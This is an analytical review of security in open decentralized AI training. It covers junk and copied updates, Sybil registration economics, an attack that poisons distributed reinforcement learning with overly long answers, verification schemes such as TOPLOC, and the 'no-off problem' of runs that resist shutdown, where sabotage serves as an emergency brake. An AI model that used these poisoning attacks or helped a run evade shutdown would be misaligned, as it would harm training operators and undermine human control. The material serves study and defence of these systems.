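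Quick checks also can't show whether a peer has done any training. A peer that keeps a current copy of the model can send two correct weights from each part, along with random values in the right format. This update passes every quick check, and only a full test shows that it is useless. Quick checks might therefore remove 90% of the junk from careless profit-seekers but almost none from someone who has studied the rules.

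Honest peers can fail these checks too. A peer with a slow connection may miss the submission window, and each miss reduces μ by a quarter. Widening the window would help such peers but also give copiers more time.

### Fees for joining

Bittensor charges for each registration. Anyone who fails and returns pays again, so a fee limits false identities with money, where the newcomers' trial proposed by Gorbunov and colleagues does so with computation. The rules in Bittensor's *Registration burn*, as of mid-2026, set the following defaults, which a subnet's owner can change:

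- Each registration raises the price by 26%.
- The price halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes.
- It cannot fall below 0.0005 TAO or rise above 100 TAO.

Three registrations in quick succession double the price. If the price started at the minimum, the 54th registration would cost the maximum of 100 TAO. Taking all 122 free places in the earlier example at once would cost about 7,300 TAO.

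A patient attacker would pay far less. The price falls by about a fifth in 24 minutes, which cancels the increase from one registration. If nobody else joined, an attacker could register one name every 24 minutes at the minimum price and fill the 122 places in about two days for 0.06 TAO. The default fee is therefore effective mainly against a sudden rush of registrations. If an owner raised the minimum to 0.5 TAO, the same slow attack would cost 61 TAO, but every honest newcomer would also pay at least 0.5 TAO.

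A registration fee deters a profit-seeker only if it exceeds what a junk identity can expect to earn before the validator stops paying it. A saboteur doesn't need to recover the fee and can spend as much as stopping the run is worth to them. Honest contributors with little money are the easiest to deter, because they have to pay before they know whether their hardware will earn anything. Bittensor describes the fee as a "spam throttle" and acknowledges that it can't influence behaviour after registration.

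### Deposits that contributors earn back

Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes a newer option meant to fill that gap, which lets a subnet turn up to 95% of the registration price into a deposit. Contributors get the deposit back gradually as they earn rewards. If validators conclude that a contributor is cheating and stop scoring them, the rewards end and the rest of the deposit stays frozen. Taostats' *Miner collateral* says the feature is live but off by default, so each subnet's owner has to enable it.

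Suppose registration costs 10 TAO, of which 8 are a deposit, and every TAO earned releases one TAO of the deposit. An honest contributor who earns 0.5 TAO every 72 minutes recovers the whole deposit in about 19 hours and so effectively pays 2 TAO to register, while someone who never earns anything loses all 10.

At the same price, such deposits are more lenient on cheaters than an ordinary fee, because cheaters also recover part of the deposit. Bittensor's guide claims instead that deposits put people who cheat successfully for a while at a financial disadvantage. In its example, the price is 10 TAO, of which 9 TAO is a deposit, and 0.2 TAO is released for every TAO earned. A cheater then breaks even after earning 8.3 TAO, compared with 10 TAO under an ordinary fee of 10 TAO.

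A deposit lets subnet owners charge a higher price without making honest contributors lose the whole amount. Taostats notes that subnets using deposits deliberately set higher prices. Poorer contributors still have to raise the full sum before starting, and contributors can lose access to their deposit if validators wrongly accuse them of cheating.

### Limited places and the disadvantage of being new

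Capping the number of places limits how much junk a validator can receive, whatever the fee. According to Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor*, a typical subnet has 256 places, and validators can occupy at most 64 of them. That leaves at least 192 for contributors. BOINC's quotas limit how many tasks each computer can receive, but not how many computers can join.

If a network only capped the number of participants, an attacker could fill the free places and shut out everyone else. Bittensor reduces this risk by evicting participants. Bittensor's *Mining* explains that once a subnet is full, each new registration removes the participant who earns the least. Participants who earn nothing because they submit junk are usually removed first.

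New participants start with no earnings, so Bittensor protects them from eviction for 4,096 blocks, or about 13.7 hours, unless the owner sets a different period. This protection also covers participants who submit junk, so an attacker who registers a new name every 24 minutes always has about 34 protected places.

If registrations come fast enough, protected participants can fill most of the subnet. According to Bittensor's *immunity_period*, if an eviction would leave ten or fewer unprotected participants, the network removes the lowest earner among the protected ones. If several of those have earned nothing, it removes the one that registered earliest. An honest newcomer waiting for a first test could therefore lose its place to a junk account that registered later.

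Favouring peers with good ratings makes newcomers wait longer to be tested. Suppose 70 rated peers and 122 newcomers fill the 192 places, and the validator tests ten updates every 21 minutes. If it chooses at random, a newcomer has an 87% chance of at least one test before its protection ends. If it reserves eight of the ten tests for rated peers, that chance falls to 47%. A newcomer must also do well in more than one test to build a score.

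On Bittensor, the links between validators and contributors that determine rewards strengthen over time, so an established contributor earns more than a newcomer who does the same work. This makes it costly for a known cheater to start again under a new name, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

A person with a home computer may be unable to compete. Learn Bittensor says that contributors to Templar need powerful H100 processors and an excellent internet connection, and that those who run only the default software will lose their places.

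### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, the largest test of Gauntlet, used an adapted version of it. Each peer needed at least eight B200 processors, which are more powerful than the H100. Peers trained for 30 steps between exchanges, and the validator selected up to 20 updates per round. The system scaled the updates relative to their median size and gave a negative score to any peer whose update improved the model more on random data than on the data assigned to that peer.

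At least 70 different peers contributed during the run. The total could be higher because Lidin and colleagues counted identification numbers, which can pass from one owner to another. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. *ImportAI*'s figure of roughly 20 peers is the number working at one time, not the total.

The system therefore left out about 7.5 updates per round, or 31%, which adds up to some 46,000 over about 6,190 rounds. Lidin and colleagues say that updates could fail validation, appear low-quality or look like copies, but they don't say how often each happened. Some of the unused updates may have been sound but left out because the 20 places were already filled.

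The organizers set rewards so that slightly more peers took part than the system needed, and a spare peer could quickly replace one that left. Participation was still lower than planned for part of the run, so the organizers had to keep the step size constant for 13,500 steps to let training continue longer and reach its target amount of data.

The run produced a competent model despite open participation. The table compares its test scores, in percent, with those of two models of similar size trained in data centres.

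| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in data and training methods. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU also depends on a short final phase of training on higher-quality data, which raised its score from 62.5 to 67.1. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so matching it does not mean Covenant-72B is close to the best models of 2026.

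0G Labs (2026), a competitor, disputes the claim that Covenant-72B is the largest model trained this way. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. In its press release, the company promises to repeat the training publicly with open results.

Covenant-72B is good evidence that strangers can train a large model together when a validator chooses whose updates to use. But honest participants needed hardware that few people own, and the validator considered only about 24 updates per round. If it fully tested five of them, as in Templar-1B, it would have tested each peer about once every five rounds.

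Lidin and colleagues report no experiment in which an attacker flooded the run with junk. The hardware requirement would not have prevented such a flood, because an attacker doesn't need eight B200 processors to generate random values. If an attacker had added 630 junk updates, then at five tests per round each honest peer would have been tested only about once every two days.

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, has since left Bittensor after a dispute, but other teams still train models there. According to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a team called Chutes announced a run in September that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. Many more people could join open runs on such cards than could join Covenant-72B, but the validators would have more updates to test even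 if nobody sent junk.

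## Junk answers in distributed reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

Reinforcement learning starts with a model that can already write text and trains it on its own answers. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers call each scored answer a rollout.

Workers can generate rollouts separately and send them to a trainer as text, so they depend on each other much less than workers who exchange gradients. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with outside contributors. Each round needed 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 questions, and any worker could supply them. If one of 100 equally fast workers disappears from such a run, the others generate its 41 answers and the batch takes about 1% longer, without anyone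 having to notice the loss or wait for a timeout.

In trial runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, learning was just as good with answers from versions of the model up to four steps old as with answers from the newest version. The trainer can therefore work on one batch while workers generate the next. In INTELLECT-2, generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so most of the computation could go to outside contributors.

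But a worker can also send text that it wrote without running the model. The scoring program usually checks only the format and the final result, and training then treats the whole answer as good or bad. INTELLECT-2 used a common method called GRPO, which compares answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

When one of four answers is right and scores 1 and the other three score 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answer more likely, including any padding or nonsense before the result. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

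### How INTELLECT-2 checked a worker's answers

Prime Intellect kept the trainer and the validators on trusted machines and let outsiders generate the answers:

1. A worker asks a server which step still needs answers and downloads the model's weights.
2. It selects its questions with a random seed, calculated as its address × the step number + the number of files it has already submitted for that step.
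3. It generates the answers and records a proof of the computation, using a method called TOPLOC.
4. It uploads a file with the answers, scores and proofs.
5. Validators check the file, and the trainer reads it only if they accept it.
6. If they reject it, the network fines the worker, which is known as slashing, and removes it from the run.

Some checks take very little computation. Validators recalculate the seed to confirm that the worker answered the questions assigned to it, which stops workers from choosing easy questions or reusing old answers. They also confirm that the trainer can load the file, because a single malformed file could cause an error in the trainer. Finally, they check that all reported numbers are within set limits. This is weaker protection, because a worker that reports a score of 1 for a wrong answer stays within the limits.

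Workers can save computation by ending answers early, so validators require each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 0.1.

### How TOPLOC works and how long it takes

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on the activations in the model's last layer. After every 32 tokens, the worker finds the 128 largest values and calculates a curve that passes through them. As in Shamir's secret sharing, a few numbers are enough to determine the curve. The proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 81 kilobytes for a 10,000-token answer.

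The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with the curve. The values don't have to match exactly, because different processors round differently. Computers store each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC accepts up to 38 differing exponents and small differences in the mantissas.

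| Comparison | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Same model with a secretly altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but the hardware comparisons used answers of only 512 tokens. INTELLECT-2 allowed answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, and rounding differences grow moderately as an answer gets longer.

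Checking is faster than generating because a model generates one token at a time and rereads its weights from memory for each one. The validator already has the complete answer, so it can process all the tokens together. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking was up to 100 times faster than generation and that producing the proofs slowed workers by about 1%. With shorter answers, the first file arrived about ten minutes after workers received new weights, and checking typically took less than a minute. Validators saved further time by checking only a random sample of the data.

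Earlier cryptographic proofs would have made such a run easy to overload. Ong and colleagues estimate that checking a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM, one of these proofs, would take about 18 days.

The 100-fold advantage applies only to answers that a worker generates with the model. An attacker who submits random text uses almost no computing power, while the validator may still have to run the model to reject it. INTELLECT-2 removed a worker after one bad file, so an attacker needed a new identity for each attempt.

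TOPLOC alone cannot detect a worker that writes an answer with a small, fast model and then runs the finished text through the required model to produce a valid proof. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probabilities that the required model gave to the chosen tokens. If another model wrote the text, many of these probabilities are close to zero.

### Protecting the servers that distribute new weights

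Workers need new weights after each round of training. In INTELLECT-2, the weights took up 62 gigabytes, and sending them to all workers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A worker with a 100-megabit connection would need 83 minutes to download them, and the trainer would finish more than three further rounds in that time.

The trainer sent the weights to a group of relay servers, which passed them on in pieces so that workers could start downloading before the complete file had arrived. This system, called SHARDCAST, had several protections against overload:

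- Each relay limited the number of requests from any one internet address.
- Its firewall accepted traffic only from workers currently active in the run, and the operators could quickly block one that misbehaved.
- Workers spread their downloads over the relays in proportion to each relay's speed multiplied by its success rate. A relay with half the success rate of an equally fast one received half as many requests.
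- After downloading, a worker compared the file's hash with one from the trainer. If they differed, it moved on to the next version instead of downloading the same one again.

Prime Intellect decided against letting workers pass weights to each other because this would have revealed their IP addresses and allowed them to attack each other directly.

These measures stop outsiders and workers that send too many requests, but an attacker can register many workers that each stay within the limit. If 100 such workers downloaded every version and submitted nothing, they would use 6.2 terabytes of relay traffic per round.

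Smaller downloads make this attack less effective. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of a model's weights look the same to workers after a typical training step. The trainer stores weights precisely, but workers use a rounded format in which a weight changes only once updates add up to roughly 1/256 of its size. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, which would take about 26 updates in the same direction at a typical step size of 0.000003.

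Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSESync, sends only the weights that have changed. It reduced the download for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and workers ended up with exactly the same weights as after a full download. They tested it in a live run over the public internet. However, each set of changes applies to the previous version, so newcomers still need a full copy first, and an attacker could keep requesting full copies under new names.

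### Correct answers that are too long

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, November 2025) showed that an attacker can do harm while passing every correctness check. The paper studied runs without a central trainer, in which each participant trains its own copy of the model on answers from all participants.

The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious, so 25% of the answers came from the attacker. Blagoev and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Each round used 32 questions with 12 answers each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for a question and its answer combined. They ran each experiment for 100 rounds and repeated it five times.

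In the denial-of-service attack, the malicious participant had the model answer each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the top-scoring answers. The honest models' answers became more than twice as long. The effect was larger when all participants answered the same questions, and also when the models had 3 billion parameters.

Suppose a question receives 12 answers. Three are long, correct answers from the attacker, and three of the nine honest answers are also correct. Every correct answer has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1. The attacker wrote half of the answers that training reinforces, so the model learns to write at length as well as to solve the problem. If all nine honest answers were correct, every advantage would be zero and the attack would have no effect on that question. The attack therefore works best while the model is still learning. Blagoev and colleagues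 also found that attackers need a larger share of the answers as the honest models improve.

Two defences were tested against this attack and three others. The first checks whether each token is among the model's 50 most probable tokens at that point. The second uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge every answer.

| What the attacker adds | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Stopped | Stopped |
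| Malicious code | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | Not stopped | Succeeded at first, but honest models unlearned it after round 50 |
| Unnecessary length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The token check can't detect the long answers because the model being trained wrote them. TOPLOC would accept them for the same reason. The judge checks for errors and irrelevant material, but these answers are correct and on topic.

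The judge also uses far more computing power than TOPLOC. It has about nine times as many parameters as the model that writes the answers, and it critiques each answer before deciding. In a separate test, it accepted only about 75% of high-quality honest solutions. Without the critique, it accepted 95% of them, but it also accepted 86% of answers with the irrelevant phrase.

Blagoev and colleagues recommend a maximum length suited to each task. The general limit of 1,024 tokens had not prevented the doubling, and a much lower one would cut off honest answers to hard problems.

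A penalty for excess length is more flexible. INTELLECT-2 included a target length in each question and calculated the reward as

reward = task score − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

The length penalty reduces the score of a correct 4,000-token answer from 1 to 0.4 when the target is 2,000 tokens. Its purpose was to let users control how long the model reasons, and nobody tested it against an attacker. It had little effect on length during the run, which ended before the model learned to follow the targets.

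### What each kind of junk costs a run

Junk answers can use up a run's computing power when validators check them, when the trainer learns from them, and when the model writes longer answers after training on them. To compare these, suppose generating a batch of honest answers takes 100 units of computing. At INTELLECT-2's ratios, checking the batch takes about 1 unit and training on it takes about 22, for a total of about 123.

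| Event | Effect on each step |
|---|---|
| Validators reject as much junk as there are honest answers | 1 extra unit for checking |
| Validators reject 100 times as much junk | 100 extra units for checking |
| A quarter of the batch is junk that passes the checks | 5.5 of the 22 training units wasted |
| The model's answers double in length | 123 extra units for generating, checking and training |

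A flood of junk answers creates extra checking work only while it lasts. Junk that reaches the trainer does more lasting harm because it changes the model. If an attacker has trained the model to write long answers, expelling the attacker doesn't shorten them, because honest workers now generate long answers with the same model. Further training might shorten them, but only if it rewards shorter answers.

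Blagoev and colleagues measured the length of the answers, not the time each round took, and their stated concern was the cost of using the finished model. Longer answers should also slow training, because each round trains on answers that the model has just written. INTELLECT-2 gives a rough idea of how much. After receiving new weights, workers needed about 22 minutes to supply enough verified answers in a run with target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, and about 29 minutes in a run with targets of 2,000 to 10,000.

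### Reliquary: fixing the random choices in advance

The long-answer attack depends on generating many answers and choosing one. Blagoev and colleagues suggested preventing this by making generation exactly repeatable from a known random seed, but did not build such a system. Reliquary, an open reinforcement learning network on Bittensor, has since used a version of this idea that allows for small differences between processors. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes Reliquary's run of October and November 2026.

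A language model gives each possible next token a score and normally chooses among the tokens at random. In Reliquary, a coordinator supplies a random number for each token, and the worker has to add it to the token's score and choose the token with the highest sum. Suppose the model scores "so" at 2.0 and "wait" at 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The sums are 2.1 and 2.4, so the worker must write "wait". The random numbers depend on the question, the model version and the answer's number within its group, so a worker can't generate 80 versions of the same answer and submit the longest.

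The trainer repeats the worker's calculation and counts how often it gets the same token, leaving out positions where the choice is nearly certain. In tests, honest workers matched the trainer at about 98.5% to 99.4% of the remaining positions, while a worker using a heavily compressed model matched at only about 85.5%. The trainer excludes answers that score below 90%. Where the tokens differ, the trainer uses its own token for training instead of the worker's, so if a worker keeps writing where the answer should have ended, the model still learns from the end marker there.

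The coordinator also scores the answers itself, so workers can't report false rewards. Unlike INTELLECT-2, it doesn't require a minimum probability for the end marker. Fanucci and El Hassani found that such a minimum would reject honest answers to instruction-following tasks, some of which ended with a marker whose probability was below one in a million.

The run trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 158 steps over 11 days with answers from 161 accounts. It accepted answers from model versions up to 16 steps old, and no step waited for a particular slow worker. Over most of the run, the trainer spent 87% of its time training and 10% waiting for enough answers. In steps 3 to 6, one worker's match rate fell as low as about 58%, because it was either faulty or forging answers, and the trainer rejected eight of its groups.

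The model improved on all eight tests, for example from 17.3% to 43.6% on a set of real programming problems. Its answers also became shorter, and the typical step fell from 104 minutes early in the run to 59 minutes later, whereas the long-answer attack would lengthen both.

Reliquary's checks add almost no computation for honest answers, because the trainer makes them while it trains. But when the trainer rejects a whole group, it has to process the group a second time to cancel its effect. The trainer's computing power limited the run's speed, so an attacker whose junk reached this stage would use up the scarcest resource twice. Rejections were rare in this run, and Fanucci and El Hassani report no test in which someone tried to cause them on purpose.

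Some defences affect only payment. The coordinator rechecks suspicious answers after the training step and withholds payment if their score changes. In 70 groups, this happened after the model had already learned from the answers.

The network pays workers for each matching token, which gives them a reason to prefer long answers, and its penalty for excessive length is at most 0.1. Workers can't redraw an answer, but they can discard a whole group of 16 answers after seeing it if they give up the payment. A saboteur with enough workers could therefore submit only the groups in which the correct answers happened to be long.

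## Central components that can still halt a run, 2024–2026

Reliquary's workers can join or leave during a run, but the run stops if the coordinator stops. Most open runs have a similar weak point. Although strangers supply much of the computing power, one organization controls the few components needed to use it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes two forms of this dependence. In algorithmic centralization, all workers synchronize the model through one server. In operational centralization, an organizer assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages resources. According to the paper, no training protocol was fully decentralized as of July 2025.

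### What a run needs besides workers

New workers first have to find the run and get permission to join. In Node-0, as Snewin describes it, they found the run through seed nodes, which were online before the first worker, and a service called the Authorizer admitted them. If both services stopped, the workers already in the run could probably continue, but no new workers could replace those that left. Pluralis-8B lost about 15 workers a day. At that rate, a run with 150 workers would have none after ten days, and one of its stages would probably be empty sooner.

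Runs also depend on the components that pass batches through the model. In Node-0, trainers carried activations and gradients between stages, and a run of this type needs at least one trainer. SENTINEL makes this dependence stricter by sending all communication between stages through trusted verifiers. If the verifiers go offline, all of these messages stop, including honest ones.

In Covenant-72B, peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare storage accounts instead of connecting to each other directly. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement because uploads are fast, Cloudflare distributes the files quickly, and a validator can fetch and check updates without making everyone wait. A large storage company can also withstand far more traffic than a home connection, but this arrangement makes every peer depend on the same company.

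The table lists the main components of four runs. The last column is inferred from each run's design, not from tests that switched the component off. "Probably" marks operators that the published descriptions do not clearly identify.

| Run | Component | Who controls it | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node-0 | Seed nodes and Authorizer | Probably Pluralis | No one new can join, and the run shrinks as workers leave |
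| Node-0 | Trainers | Probably Pluralis | The remaining trainers take over; without any, training stops |
| Node-0 | Directory (DHT) for each stage | Whoever runs the trainers | Workers in that stage lose track of each other, which can stall the whole model |
| Node-0 | Health monitor | Probably Pluralis | Operators lose their overview, but training continues |
| Psyche | Approval of participants | Probably the run's organizers | No one new can join |
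| Psyche | Witnesses | Participants | If too few report, peers can't agree on which updates arrived |
| Psyche | Solana blockchain | Many separate computers | The run probably pauses until the blockchain resumes |
| INTELLECT-2 | Server that assigns steps | Probably Prime Intellect | Workers don't know which answers the run needs |
| INTELLECT-2 | Trainer | Prime Intellect | The model stops learning |
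| INTELLECT-2 | Validators | Prime Intellect | The trainer runs out of approved answers |
| INTELLECT-2 | Relay servers | Probably Prime Intellect | Workers switch to another relay; without any, they keep using old weights, which become too outdated after a few steps |
| Covenant-72B | Validator | Probably Covenant AI | Nobody selects the updates for the next round |
| Covenant-72B | Storage accounts | Each participant, on Cloudflare's service | One closed account removes one peer's update; a failure of the service stops the exchange |
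| Covenant-72B | Bittensor blockchain | Its validators, with three people in charge of upgrades | Registration and payment stop, and the run loses the system that coordinates its peers |

Spare copies protect some of these components against accidents. INTELLECT-2's workers can switch relays, and an organizer can start extra trainers. But a stolen password, a court order or a bankruptcy can take down all the copies at once if one company controls them.

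Accidental failures of central components don't necessarily delay a run by much. If a 40-day run depends on four components that are each down 0.1% of the time, and their failures don't overlap, it loses about four hours. An attacker can stop the same run by keeping any one of the four offline.

### No recorded sabotage in two open runs

The published accounts of Node-0 and Covenant-72B describe no deliberate attempt to halt training. Lidin and colleagues mention updates that appeared to have been submitted in bad faith, but their example is suspected copying.

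This is weak evidence that either run was safe. If every open run had an even chance of attracting a saboteur, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two runs attracted one. The operators might also have failed to recognize an attack. Node-0 checked whether workers were running the correct code but did not verify their results. Its averaging rounds failed so often for ordinary reasons that a few workers disconnecting on purpose would not have stood out.

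Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Neither model was close to the frontier, so stopping its training would have helped a competitor very little. A run that threatened someone's business or a government's policy would be a more likely target.

Bittensor hosted Covenant-72B. A theft there and a dispute between Bittensor's founder and a developer showed how trouble at the host can affect the training that depends on it.

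### The wallet thefts of July 2024

On 22 May 2024, according to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. When users unlocked their wallets with it, the program sent their keys to the attacker.

The attacker waited until 2 July to use the keys. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the sequence that evening, in UTC:

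- At 7:06 p.m. the attacker began emptying wallets.
- At 7:26 p.m. the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor, noticed the unusual transfers.
- At 7:41 p.m. it put the network's validators behind a firewall, so that no other computer could connect to the blockchain. All transactions stopped.

The attacker took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. Some of it was trapped because Manifold and a partner had closed the bridge for moving TAO to another blockchain. The attacker didn't know this and sent another 10,000 TAO into the bridge.

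The Opentensor Foundation said that the theft had not affected the blockchain itself, so the halt was the foundation's own decision. Two days later, the most recent completed transaction was about 35 hours old, and the foundation was still reviewing its code. It later announced that it would fully open the network within an hour, with all transaction types available again.

Neither Manifold nor The Block mentions any effect on training. Contributors to Subnet 9, Bittensor's model-training competition, worked separately at the time, and a blockchain halt doesn't switch off their machines. But contributors could not register, and the network could not record new scores or payments, so the halt probably interrupted the competition more than the training itself.

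A shared run could have lost more, since a 35-hour halt would have lasted about 100 rounds at Covenant-72B's pace. Peers could still have reached each other's files at Cloudflare, but they relied on the blockchain for coordination, and Lidin and colleagues describe no substitute for it.

The theft also exposed a dependency that is missing from the table. Workers in an open run usually install the same software from the same place. Someone who can replace that software can attack all of them at once, without defeating timeouts, validators or robust averaging.

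### Covenant AI's exit in April 2026

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that is supposed to have no one in control. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people jointly hold the keys for network upgrades, and Dare alleged that Steeves in effect controls all three. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

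Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." Emissions are the rewards that Bittensor pays out. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he says that he sold some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets because the subnets were not running and were withholding nearly all of their contributors' rewards. He added that his sales changed the subnets' rewards in the same way anyone's would. He did not respond to the claim that he controls the upgrade keys.

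The way Bittensor divides rewards may explain part of the disagreement. The German news site BTC-ECHO reports that a subnet receives rewards only if more money flows into it than out. If investors put 100 TAO into a subnet and withdraw 70, the net inflow is 30 TAO and the subnet gets a share of the rewards. If one large investor then withdraws another 40 TAO by selling, the balance falls to −10 and the rewards stop. A single investor can therefore end a subnet's income without using any special power. Steeves said his sales were less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and the published statements don't show whether they stopped any rewards.

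TAO Daily reported earlier that Templar, Covenant's training subnet, had withheld rewards. That report supports Steeves's description, but it doesn't show who caused the later loss of rewards.

The dispute did not interrupt Covenant-72B, which was finished by March. Its effect on later training is less certain. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that contributors restarted all three subnets from open-source code without a central operator. They renamed the training subnet Teutonic and planned to train a trillion-parameter model in May. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers, published the article in April, before the planned run. The article gives no training results from the restarted subnets.

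Covenant AI had published the finished model and several intermediate versions under an open licence, so if the company had left halfway through the run, another team could plausibly have continued from an intermediate version. That team would have needed a validator with enough hardware, access to the training data and contributors willing to stay.

Keeping contributors might have been the hardest part. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement and was at about $262 the next day. For the honest contributor in the earlier example, who spends $8 a day to earn $10, the first fall reduces the daily profit from $2 to 43 cents, and the second turns it into a loss of 25 cents. An event that sharply lowers the token's price can therefore leave a run without workers even if every computer and server still works.

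Steeves responded to the exit by proposing that subnet owners lock up their tokens for long periods. According to BlockEden.xyz, owners would lose voting power and ownership rights if they stopped renewing the lock. The lock would make leaving more expensive, but an owner could still switch off the validator that a run depends on.

### The case for runs that no one controls

Dare objected to one person's power over Bittensor, and supporters of decentralized training object to the power of large AI companies for the same reason. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that control over chips, cloud services and data decides who can build AI, and that networks of smaller participants could remove this bottleneck. BTC-ECHO reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called decentralized training a "political technology" because it would let people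 outside the big companies take part in developing AI.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) defends the idea in more detail. Long works at Pluralis and so has a stake in it. In his scheme, Protocol Learning, contributors receive a share in the model proportional to the computing they provide. The network keeps the model split among them so that no one can copy the whole.

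He argues that companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can't give it away forever, so open models will not prevent a few companies and states from dominating. For example, if most pupils learn from AI tutors built on a handful of models, a handful of companies will shape how those pupils understand the world. Pooled training would let smaller countries own part of a leading model and influence its design. It would also reduce the pressure to race, because rivals would gain more by working together.

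Long also expects pooled training to be safer in some ways. The data and methods would be public, so outsiders could look for hidden faults. And if no one can copy the weights, no one can remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result. But he goes too far in claiming that openness removes the entire risk of poisoned models, because a harmful example can go unnoticed in public data, and a malicious worker can send false gradients without changing the published method.

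A run that can be stopped could provide most of these benefits. Contributors could own a model jointly, publish its data and still agree on a way to shut it down. Resistance to shutdown matters mainly to people who fear that a government or company would misuse the power to stop a run.

### The no-off problem

Long considers the lack of an off switch the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. A company can cut the power to its own data centre, but he argues that a model on a decentralized network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold it. A model split into 16 stages across 1,600 machines could in principle run on 16 of them, so 99% could leave without stopping it, as long as each stage kept at least one.

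Participants would also have a financial reason to stay. Their shares would be worth more if the model were more capable, and anyone who left would give up income that others continued to collect. Long adds that a model able to influence people could attract replacements for those who leave.

He estimates that payment could attract enormous resources. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts of power on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. Mining does not involve the kind of arithmetic that training needs, so although the comparison shows how much equipment payment can attract, it does not show how large a model the miners could train.

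### Sabotage as an emergency brake

Long suggests that outsiders could halt a dangerous run with what he calls a model derailment attack. They would join repeatedly and send bad gradients until the model stopped learning. This would be a denial-of-service attack, though the attackers would consider its purpose good.

Whether an attack with false gradients works depends on how the network checks them. In one design that Long describes, contributors put down a deposit, the network repeats only some of their calculations, and anyone caught sending a false gradient loses the deposit. Suppose the deposit is $100 per gradient and the network checks one in ten. A government that sends 10,000 false gradients loses about $100,000, and 9,000 of them get through. If the network instead catches 99.99% before using them, the government loses about $1 million and gets one through.

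A run that is well defended against saboteurs is thus also harder to stop in an emergency. Long acknowledges that with nearly perfect checking, physical measures such as disrupting communication networks might be the only option left. If the checks are weak, bad gradients can still stop the run, but anyone with enough money can send them, including a competitor. Bad gradients also affect only a model that is still in training, so they can't stop people from using a finished one.

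### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* compares Long's concern with the risk from models whose weights are already public. Anyone can download these models, but running them at scale still takes specialized computers, usually in data centres that a government can find. A true peer-to-peer network would remove that point of control. The paper takes no position on whether decentralization is good overall. It suggests judging how much risk decentralization adds, and says that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society can develop adequate defences.

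*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI rules through control of chips and data centres, is more pessimistic. It warns that regulators have no single target in a peer-to-peer run and that, if distributed training continues to grow, they could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest runs. It also discusses Mueller, a sceptic who considers control of AI computing unrealistic because it would require control of all distributed computing. Epoch AI, however, expects decentralized training to remain behind the frontier for the rest of this decade.

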